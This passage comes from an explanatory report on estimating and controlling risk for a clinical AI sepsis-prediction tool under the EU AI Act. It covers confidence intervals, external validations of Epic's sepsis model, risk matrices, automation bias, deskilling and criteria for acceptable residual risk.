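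The provider has to define "serious" before it counts anything. It could use the definition in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on device software: an injury or illness that is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs treatment to prevent such permanent effects. One hazardous situation can lead to harms of different severity, each with its own P2. Of the 100 missed patients, perhaps 10 suffer serious harm, 30 stay in hospital a few days longer, and 60 recover as well as they would have with an alert. A provider that records only the most likely outcome will overlook the serious harm, including any deaths.

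The same method works for false alarms. The tool raises 950 of them, so they are far more common than missed cases. Suppose doctors respond to one false alarm in ten with antibiotics, and one in a thousand of those patients has a severe allergic reaction. That gives about 0.1 severe reactions per 10,000 admissions, a hundredth of the serious harm from missed cases. False alarms would do much more harm if the drug were riskier or the hospital gave antibiotics after every alert.

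Some practitioners reject the split. In *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an online discussion among regulatory specialists, Dan O'Leary calls it "pedagogical and not practical" and points out that Annex C creates no requirements. The boundary can be arbitrary, since a nurse's routine check might prevent either the hazardous situation or the harm that follows from it. The product of P1 and P2 is the same either way, provided the team counts the check only once. The split is still useful for a trained model, because test data can supply much of P1, while P2 depends on medical evidence that the model's developers probably don't have.

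### Why software engineers assume the fault will happen

Engineers can estimate how often a pump's valve will fail by counting failures among thousands of valves. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming error is present in every copy from the first day and can produce the same wrong result whenever certain conditions occur. If developers knew enough about an error to say how often it would appear, they would usually fix it.

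For this reason, BSI's *Medical device software*, the British edition of an international guide to applying ISO 14971 to software, advises manufacturers to focus on finding possible faults and to evaluate most of the resulting risks by severity alone. The FDA warns that unrealistically low probabilities can lead to inappropriate risk controls. It tells manufacturers to set the probability of software failure to 1 where a worst-case estimate is appropriate.

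This doesn't make harm certain, because P2 can still be low. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, the 2006 edition of IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software, required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of failure. The 2015 amendment limited that assumption to the software's safety classification, so manufacturers can use more realistic figures when they estimate risk. Johner suggests that carefully developed and tested new software should fail in at most 1% of uses. This is a rule of thumb, so a provider would still need evidence for its own product.

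The provider has to estimate the model's error rate rather than assume that the model always fails. A trained model makes errors during normal operation, and testers can count them without knowing their causes. Assuming that the model always fails would also make the estimate useless, because every patient with sepsis would count as missed and P1 would be 5% whether the tool's sensitivity was 99% or 50%.

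Apart from the model, an AI system is still ordinary software. If the laboratory changes the unit for creatinine, the program either converts the values or it doesn't, and the model's sensitivity doesn't measure this. It seems sensible to assume the conversion will fail, measure the model's error rate, and include both in the same risk assessment.

### How much a test can establish

Suppose the test of the invented tool included 500 patients with sepsis and the tool caught 400. The true sensitivity for similar patients may be higher or lower than 80%, because another 500 patients would have given a slightly different result. For a proportion p measured on n independent cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

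p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

If the provider repeated the test many times with new patients, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true value. Here the margin is 3.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. That means about 83 to 118 missed patients per 10,000 admissions, or 8 to 12 serious harms if P2 is exactly 10%.

Sensitivity is much harder to estimate precisely for subgroups. If only 50 of the patients with sepsis were over 85, a sensitivity of 80% in that group would have a margin of 11 points, so the tool might catch anywhere from 69% to 91% of them. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. For a margin of 3.5 points in each of five age groups, the provider would need about 2,500 patients with sepsis, which at 5% prevalence means collecting records from 50,000 admissions.

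This uncertainty also affects the performance acceptance criterion. If the limit is 80% and the tool scores exactly 80%, the true figure is about as likely to be below the limit as above it. A stricter provider could require the whole confidence interval to lie above 80%. With 500 cases, the tool would then have to catch at least 417, or 83.4%.

NSF notes that ISO/TS 24971-2 mentions sample size and thresholds for detecting drift but does not develop either. In CEN's edition of the final draft, the clause on risk estimation is less than a page long.

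The formula fails when testers see no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose they look for a rare but dangerous output, such as one patient's score appearing under another patient's name, and find none in 3,000 trials. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

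For 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1%. A tool that passed the test perfectly could still produce 1,000 dangerous outputs in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, the provider would need about three million trials with no dangerous output, so testing alone can rarely justify a claim that a dangerous failure is extremely rare.

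### When the trials aren't independent

The calculation also assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the conditions in which people will use the tool. That assumption fails easily. For example, a tool that scores patients every 15 minutes produces 3,000 scores for one patient in about a month. If it handles that patient well once, it will probably do so again, so most of those scores add little information.

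Statisticians sometimes correct for this with an effective sample size,

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of scores per patient and ρ (rho) is the correlation between scores for the same patient. Suppose the 3,000 scores came from 30 patients with 100 scores each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is only about 59, and the limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 5%. Running the same 30 records again would add nothing, because a model without any randomness gives the same answer every time.

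Dependence is most dangerous when one fault repeats at every site. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of a serious failure in their sepsis tool. On average, one hospital a year has a failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in a million. But if all the hospitals run the same model and a faulty update reaches them together, there may be a 1% chance per year that all 100 fail at once. The average is still one hospital a year, so a risk estimate that reports only the average is the same in both cases. Neighbouring hospitals could help each other through an isolated failure, but not if they all have the same problem.

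Dependence between failures can also make a backup useless. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, which reproduces terms from a safety standard for road vehicles, defines dependent failures as ones whose probability of occurring together isn't the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose the invented hospital adds a second program that also misses 20% of sepsis cases. If the two programs err independently, the pair misses 4% of cases, or 20 of the 500 patients. If both look for fever and miss the same patients without one, the second program catches none of the 100 patients the first one misses.

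The COVID-19 pandemic showed how one event can affect many hospitals at once. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, alerts from a widely used sepsis model rose significantly across 24 hospitals after the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. Some of these alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But the alerts created extra work at all the hospitals when their staff were least able to handle it.

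### The Epic Sepsis Model

That model was the Epic Sepsis Model, from the US medical records company Epic Systems. It gives patients a score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The AUC was 63%, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's threshold score of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

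The model missed a case in 4.4% of hospitalisations, a P1 more than four times that of the invented tool. It also added fairly little to what doctors were already doing. Of the 843 cases it caught, doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183. The study didn't estimate P2, so it doesn't show how many patients came to harm because staff relied on the model.

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. It also said that the researchers' threshold was low and would suit a team that wanted to catch as many cases as possible, and that customers could see the full formula. The lack of local tuning is a better objection than the low threshold. The low threshold explains some of the false alarms, but with a higher one the model would have missed even more patients, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

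Part of the gap came from different definitions. In Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), one of the researchers said that Epic wasn't wrong in its own analysis but had defined the onset of sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. In the model's favour, Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions an analysis of 11,500 patients in which Epic's system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Other improvements in care could also explain this association.

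Later research makes it unlikely that the Michigan result was a local accident. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays and calculated an AUC of 65%. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means that almost all of the variation between results reflects real differences in the model's performance rather than chance. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. A narrow confidence interval from one hospital is therefore a poor guide to performance at another. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model also couldn't separate high-risk from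 low-risk patients before they received treatment, so it may have been picking up doctors' own suspicions.

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the locally tuned model at four US health systems. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a version without local tuning at three Boston-area hospitals, where staff didn't see its scores.

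| | Original model, Michigan | Revised model, four health systems | Revised model, Boston area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits or stays | 38,455 | 227,091 | 31,951 |
| AUC | 63% | 82% to 92% | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 62% |
| Specificity | 83% | 83% to 96% | 88% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 12% | 13% to 26% | 14.5% |

The revised model beat the original on every measure at all four health systems. It still worked moderately well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. However, the score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss a very different share of sepsis cases. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

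Even the 60% sensitivity depends on which patients are included. The revised model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then and had no blood count result. In Michigan, that removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed cases lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. The definition of sepsis also required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the figures leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

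Tuttle and colleagues found that the unit of analysis matters just as much. The AUC of 86% uses one score per hospital stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest in the whole stay. When they evaluated predictions hour by hour, the average AUC was 62%, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alarm fatigue, reduced the AUC to 53% in a simulation, barely better than guessing. The hour-to-hour AUC was higher in the four-system study, at 75% to 85% for predicting sepsis within 12 hours, but the two studies used different methods and only one used tuned models. A provider that estimates P1 should say whether the probability is per patient, per alert or per score.

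Patients under 34 are a real example of a small subgroup in the Boston data. They had only 54 sepsis cases, and the model caught 35% of them. The formula for a proportion gives a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 22% to 48%. Even the top of this wide range is well below the 67% sensitivity for patients over 69.

### When nobody has reliable frequencies

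Some hazards have no usable error rate. No test can show how often someone will tamper with the training data, for example, and there may be no past cases to count for catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. ISO/TR 24971, the general guide to ISO 14971, has a separate clause on risks whose probability can't be estimated.

One approach is to rank these hazards by severity first, which keeps people from dismissing a serious hazard by giving it an invented low probability. The FDA does something similar when it asks for more documentation if a software failure could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, assessed before any risk controls are applied. But almost any failure in a hospital product can lead to a death if enough other things go wrong, so ranking by severity alone can give half the hazards the top rank. The FDA uses the word "probable"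 to exclude purely hypothetical risks, but someone still has to judge which risks are purely hypothetical.

Expert elicitation can help when there is no good data but people have relevant experience. The provider might ask five intensive care doctors to estimate P2, the share of missed patients who suffer serious harm. It should first define the patient, the delay and the harm, so that the doctors all answer the same question. Each doctor then gives a low, a best and a high estimate in private, so that a senior colleague doesn't influence the rest. They then compare their reasons and can revise their figures. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In a method developed by Roger Cooke, they also answer test questions with known answers, and those who give accurate and informative ranges get more weight.

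Suppose the doctors' best estimates are 4%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 30%. With 100 missed patients, they imply 4 to 30 serious harms, a much wider range than the 8 to 12 that came from the uncertainty about sensitivity. A larger test of the model would therefore barely improve the risk estimate, and the provider would learn more by following up patients the tool missed.

Averaging the five estimates would hide this disagreement, so it is better to keep it in the analysis as a set of scenarios. The scenarios are for 10,000 admissions to the invented hospital.

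| Scenario | Sensitivity | Missed patients | P2 | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 83.5% | 83 | 4% | 3 |
| Central | 80% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Unfavourable | 76.5% | 118 | 30% | 35 |
| The tool does as badly as Epic's original model did in Michigan | 33% | 335 | 10% | 34 |

The range from 3 to 35 harms isn't a confidence interval, because nobody has worked out how likely each scenario is. It also leaves out changes in the share of patients who have sepsis. But the provider can still see from it that poor performance at a new hospital could raise the estimated number of harms as much as using the most pessimistic doctor's estimate of P2. If the tool would be unacceptable at 35 harms but acceptable at 10, the provider knows which uncertainties it has to reduce before release.

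### The trouble with risk matrices

Many companies instead put their estimates into a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. The colour of each cell indicates whether the risk is low, medium or high. A matrix is quick to make and easy to explain to managers, and it doesn't require precise numbers.

Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. These matrices can also give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

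Suppose a matrix for the invented hospital has a frequency band for 1 to 10 events a year and another for 11 to 100. Harms of up to 10 extra days in hospital count as "moderate" and longer ones as "serious". One hazard affects 11 patients a year and keeps each of them in hospital for 11 extra days, so it falls in the upper band on both scales and gets a "high" rating. Another affects 90 patients a year and keeps each of them in for 9 extra days, so it falls in the same frequency band but counts as moderate and gets a "medium" rating. The first hazard adds 121 days in hospital in total and the second adds 810, yet a team that follows the ratings will deal with the first one first.

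Cox found that risk matrices can be worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that common hazards are mild and severe ones are rare. Much safety work deals with hazards that follow this pattern.

The width of the probability bands makes this worse, because one hazard can be 90 times as likely as another and still fall in the same cell. Johner observes that each band usually covers two orders of magnitude and concludes that manufacturers don't need very precise estimates. A provider can also make its matrix look better without making anyone safer, by splitting one hazard into several. If late blood results harm 24 patients a year, the provider can list the night shift, the weekend and network failures as separate hazards with 8 patients each, and all three fall into the lower band.

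A matrix may be good enough for a first sort of a long list. For risks near the limit of what is acceptable, the provider should record the estimated number of harms, its range, and the sources of both figures. It can then use these numbers, rather than the matrix's colours, to work out which risk is larger.

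## Reducing the risk and judging what remains

The provider of the hypothetical sepsis tool estimates that missed cases will lead to about 10 serious harms in 10,000 admissions. It now has to reduce that number and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the tool.

Safety engineers choose controls in a set order of preference. They first try to remove the hazard by design, then add protective measures, and rely on information and training only for what is left. Design comes first because it depends least on people behaving as planned. If the tool won't open for maternity patients, it can't give a misleading result about them, whereas a warning in the manual works only if a nurse has read it and remembers it when using the tool.

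The EU has written this order into law. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk systems must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. They must then control the risks they can't eliminate and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

### Removing the hazard by design

The surest way to avoid the hazards of a trained model is to use a simple rule instead. The hospital could add up points for fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and call a doctor when the total passes a limit. Suppose this rule catches 390 of the 500 sepsis cases and the model catches 400, with the same number of false alarms. If one missed patient in ten suffers serious harm, the model prevents about one more serious harm than the rule. But the model also exposes the hospital to drift, hidden errors in the labels and a product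 that few people on the ward can check. The provider can make this comparison by running both on the same records. The rule has a risk too, because nurses may not add up the points on a busy night.

If the provider keeps the model, it can restrict which patients the model is used for. The software itself has to refuse to score excluded patients, because a sentence in the instructions isn't a design control. Testers can check this by trying to open the tool for a patient on the maternity ward, and then for a pregnant patient on a general ward. If the tool opens only for the second patient, the software is checking the ward instead of checking for pregnancy. The restriction also adds a risk, because nurses who move between wards may assume that a patient without alerts is well.

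Better data can remove some errors. For example, specialists could relabel the records of older patients who had sepsis without a fever, so that the model stops learning that such patients are healthy. The provider needs relabelled test records to verify the improvement, since the old labels contain the same mistakes. It also has to repeat its other tests, because more training can make the model worse for patients it used to handle well.

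### Adding protective measures

Protective measures leave the model's errors in place but make them less likely to hurt someone.

| Measure | Example for the sepsis tool | How to verify it | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | The software rejects creatinine values that are too low to be real | Feed in results in the wrong unit | It may reject a true but extreme value from a very ill patient |
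| Abstention | The screen shows "not enough data" when the model is too uncertain | Follow up the patients who got no score | Extra work, and staff may read "no score" as "low risk" |
| Independent limit | A fixed rule raises an alert at very low blood pressure, whatever the model's score | Run the rule on patients the model missed | More false alarms |
| Safe fallback | Nurses return to timed checks when blood results stop arriving | Disconnect the tool during a drill | Nurses may be out of practice |

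An input check can catch only implausible values. If a laboratory switched from reporting creatinine in micromoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, a lower limit of 20 would reveal the change, because almost every result would fall below it. But an input check would not flag a temperature of 37 that a nurse entered without measuring it, just to close a form, because 37 is a plausible temperature.

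Abstention can make a tool look better without making patients safer. Suppose the sepsis tool abstains for 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, including 80 with sepsis, of whom it would have caught 40. Among the other 420 patients with sepsis, it catches 360 and misses 60, so its sensitivity rises from 80% to 86%. Whether patients are safer depends on what nurses do about the 1,000 without a score. If they find 60 of the 80 cases, the hospital misses 80 patients in total, compared with 100 without abstention. If they are too busy and find only 30, it misses 110.

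Abstention also fails when the model is confidently wrong, as it would be if it had learned that older patients without a fever are healthy. Even so, a provider should be able to say when its system stops. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions for checking compliance with the AI Act, including whether a system automatically suspends operation when uncertainty or risk passes a set threshold.

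### Informing and training users

The sepsis tool's instructions for nurses should state that it misses one case in five and that they should not skip an examination just because there is no alert. Training could include real cases that the tool missed. The provider has to observe what nurses do afterwards to verify that this works, because attendance records only show who was present.

Some evidence suggests that training users isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received a language model's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received it without these errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect the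 physicians from being misled.

Writing a training course about a hazard may also lead a provider to feel that it has dealt with the hazard and stop looking for a design change.

### Human oversight as a control

Providers often treat a human decision-maker as the main safeguard against a model's errors, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and oversight under the Act, notes that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must give this job to competent, trained staff with enough authority to do it. The paper stresses that having a person present isn't enough if they can't override the output.

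For the sepsis tool, however, the power to override helps mainly with false alarms. A missed patient produces no alert, so clinicians have nothing to override and must find the patient independently. The value of oversight then depends on how often they do:

serious harms = missed patients × (1 − share found by clinicians) × probability of serious harm if nobody finds the patient.

If clinicians find half of the 100 missed patients, 50 remain and the serious harms fall from 10 to 5. But if they rely on the tool and find only one in five, 80 patients remain and the serious harms fall only to 8, so a provider that counted on preventing five harms would have prevented two.

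Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

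| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The problem is probably smaller in practice than in this experiment. Sánchez notes that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice.

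A smaller study is closer to the sepsis tool because it includes cancers that the AI failed to mark. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. For the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they seem to have found it easier to dismiss a false mark than to notice a missing one. All the readers worked without AI first, so familiarity with the cases may have affected the results.

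AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that researchers advise vendors to set thresholds that minimise missed cancers. They also advise against showing more marks, because readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none. Vendors can't easily do both, because lowering a threshold usually produces more marks.

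Experience may protect some readers from automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of inexperienced readers' ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. This is weak evidence that senior doctors are safe, because each group gave only 30 readings per condition and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong.

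The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch suggested remedies including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure users feel accountable for their decisions. These are plausible, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. But none of these remedies gives the sepsis tool's provider a number to use in its risk estimate.

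### Does using AI erode skill?

Oversight also depends on clinicians keeping the skills they need when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for skill loss at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. After the introduction, the date determined whether a colonoscopy used AI. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI by the same 19 experienced doctors. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

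The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but unmeasured differences between the patients in the two periods could also explain it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Colonoscopies with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. This could mean that the doctors had become less attentive even with AI, or that fewer of the new patients had adenomas.

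Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, they counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
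| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed, but the results don't rule out some skill loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In the Polish study, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The intervals overlap, so a moderate decline is compatible with both studies. The two studies also used different AI products and counted different growths.

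Skill loss would matter most when the sepsis tool breaks down, because the fallback depends on nurses recognising sepsis without alerts. A hospital that has used the tool for three years may have many nurses who have never had to do this. The hospital could schedule some shifts without the tool to give nurses practice, although patients on those shifts would lose its benefits.

### When AI and clinicians do better together

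The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

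| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening failed to detect and that appear between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the main outcome because finding more cancers at screening would matter less if just as many appeared later. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported screening passed, but they can't claim that it reduced interval cancers. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding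 cancers that would never have caused harm).

This result is compatible with automation bias. If an AI tool misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the British study, that alone lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. But if readers also become at least 3.6 points better at finding the other 90% of cancers, they still find more cancers overall with the AI than without it. The few patients whose cancers the AI misses are worse off, but a trial that reports only the total won't show this.

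A provider can't infer from the Swedish trial that oversight will work for a sepsis tool. In the trial, radiologists looked at every mammogram, but a nurse may not check a patient at all unless there is an alert. The provider needs to test the staff and the tool together. For example, the provider could run simulated night shifts in which some patients have sepsis but no alert, randomly give half of the nurses the tool, and count how many of these patients each group finds. If the nurses with the tool find fewer, the provider should use the number they found in the risk estimate.

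### Setting the criteria for acceptable risk

Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk be "judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who should make that judgement or what standard they should use. The draft CEN-CENELEC standard lets providers set the levels of acceptable risk, but it has separate clauses on the criteria for individual risks and for the overall residual risk.

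Four common kinds of criteria for judging the remaining risk can give different answers for the same product. Suppose that before the sepsis tool arrived, the invented hospital's staff found 440 of the 500 sepsis cases in time, including half of the 100 that the tool would miss. Of the 60 patients they missed, 6 suffered serious harm. With the tool, 5 patients would suffer serious harm if staff stay vigilant, and 8 if they come to rely on it.

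| Criterion | Rule for the sepsis tool | 5 serious harms | 8 serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | At most 10 serious harms in 10,000 admissions | Pass | Pass |
| Current practice | No more than the 6 that occur without the tool | Pass | Fail |
| Reduction as far as possible | No feasible control left out | Depends on the controls left | Depends on the controls left |
| Benefit against risk | Benefits outweigh the harm | Probably a pass | Open to dispute |

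A fixed limit is easy to check and hard to loosen afterwards, but it doesn't account for what would happen to patients without the product. Here it allows a tool that makes the hospital more dangerous. At a hospital where 40 patients a year suffer serious harm from missed sepsis, the same limit would block a tool that cut that number to 12.

Comparison with current practice avoids this problem, but the hospital must know how many cases it misses today, and many hospitals don't. A provider can also benefit from choosing a weak comparison. Epic's original sepsis model was widely used but performed poorly, so outperforming a widely used product doesn't necessarily mean that a new one performs well.

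The wording in Article 9, reduction "as far as technically feasible", sounds the strictest. Taken literally, it would require endless work, because a provider can always collect more data. In practice, people look to the state of the art, which CEN-CENELEC defines as what is generally accepted as good practice, not necessarily the latest research. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of research on the Act, compares this to a pressure valve, because a company that meets the state of the art can say it has reduced the risk as far as possible. The institute questions whether standards bodies, or the big technology companies whose habits shape the state of the art, have the expertise or legitimacy to decide this when fundamental rights are at risk.

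The alternative it describes is to require what is reasonable, which forces people to discuss the trade-off openly. Suppose the hospital could cut the 8 serious harms to 5 by adding three five-minute nursing checks per patient. Over 10,000 admissions, that is 2,500 hours of work, or more than 800 hours for each serious harm prevented. One person may find this obviously worthwhile, while another may point out that the nurses would have to neglect other patients.

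CEN notes that medical device manufacturers must also show that the benefits of the intended use outweigh the overall residual risk. Suppose the sepsis tool causes two more cases of serious harm than current practice but lets 400 patients go home a day earlier. It is hard to say how many avoided hospital days would justify one failed kidney, and the benefits and harms fall on different patients. Providers also have an incentive to estimate the benefits generously, so the evidence for them should be as good as the evidence for the harm.

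For a tool added to an existing service, comparison with current practice seems the most informative of the four criteria, perhaps with a fixed limit to protect groups whose risk the average hides. Whichever criterion a provider chooses, it should decide in advance whether only the central estimate must meet it or the unfavourable estimate must as well. In the earlier scenarios, the estimate for missed cases ranged from 3 to 35 serious harms, so this decision could matter more than the choice of criterion.

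### Can rights be weighed like injuries?

The AI Act applies the same risk test to fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, as to health and safety. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) says that accepting residual risk belongs to the language of product safety rather than that of a bill of rights.

The sepsis example shows the difficulty. The tool misses half of the patients who speak little English. Suppose an update would miss more of them but fewer other patients.

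| | Current version | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Missed patients who speak little English (of 100) | 50 | 70 |
| Other missed patients (of 400) | 50 | 20 |
| Serious harms, if one missed patient in ten suffers one | 10 | 9 |

The update would reduce the number of serious harms. But the tool would then miss 70% of one group and 5% of the other, and few people would accept that one fewer injury is enough reason to adopt it. Other interferences with rights can't be assessed with the formula at all. If the tool recorded every conversation at the bedside, the probability of an interference with privacy would be 100%, and the only question would be whether the hospital could justify it.

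*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that quantifying risk is compatible with protecting rights, but not if risk is simply the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. It interprets the Act's "combination" of probability and severity as a balancing exercise, in which people weigh the risk to rights against the system's purpose. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes a similar two-step method. An assessor estimates the size of the risk from scenarios in which several factors interact, then weighs the application's benefits against its detriments.

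European courts already do something like this when they review limits on rights. They ask whether a measure pursues a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary, and imposes a burden proportionate to its benefit. Testing can help answer some of these questions. For example, it could show that the provider would get the same improvement by retraining on more records of patients who speak little English, which would make the update's wider gap unnecessary. It can't determine how much inequality an avoided injury justifies. Some rights, such as freedom from torture and degrading treatment, allow no balancing, so no level of interference with them is acceptable.

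It therefore seems reasonable to estimate interferences with rights but not to add them to the injuries. The provider can record who bears each interference, how serious it is and what alternatives exist, and then justify it separately. CEN-CENELEC's draft has an annex on acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but it is informative, so providers don't have to follow it. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) trace the main difficulties of risk-based AI regulation to this kind of risk. It also matters who takes part in the judgement. According to Oxford Law Blogs, only a narrow class of deployers has to assess the impact on fundamental rights before using a system.

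### Overall residual risk and the safety case

A provider can't judge the overall residual risk just by adding up the individual ones, because controls affect each other. Similarly, under Article 9(4), providers must consider how the Act's requirements interact when applied together.

Suppose the fixed blood pressure rule catches 30 of the 100 patients whom the sepsis model misses. If clinicians still find half of the other 70, serious harms fall from 5 to 3.5. But the rule also produces more false alarms. If these keep nurses so busy that they find only one in five of those 70, serious harms rise from 5 to 5.6. A test of the rule by itself would show the 30 extra patients caught but not the patients missed because nurses were busier.

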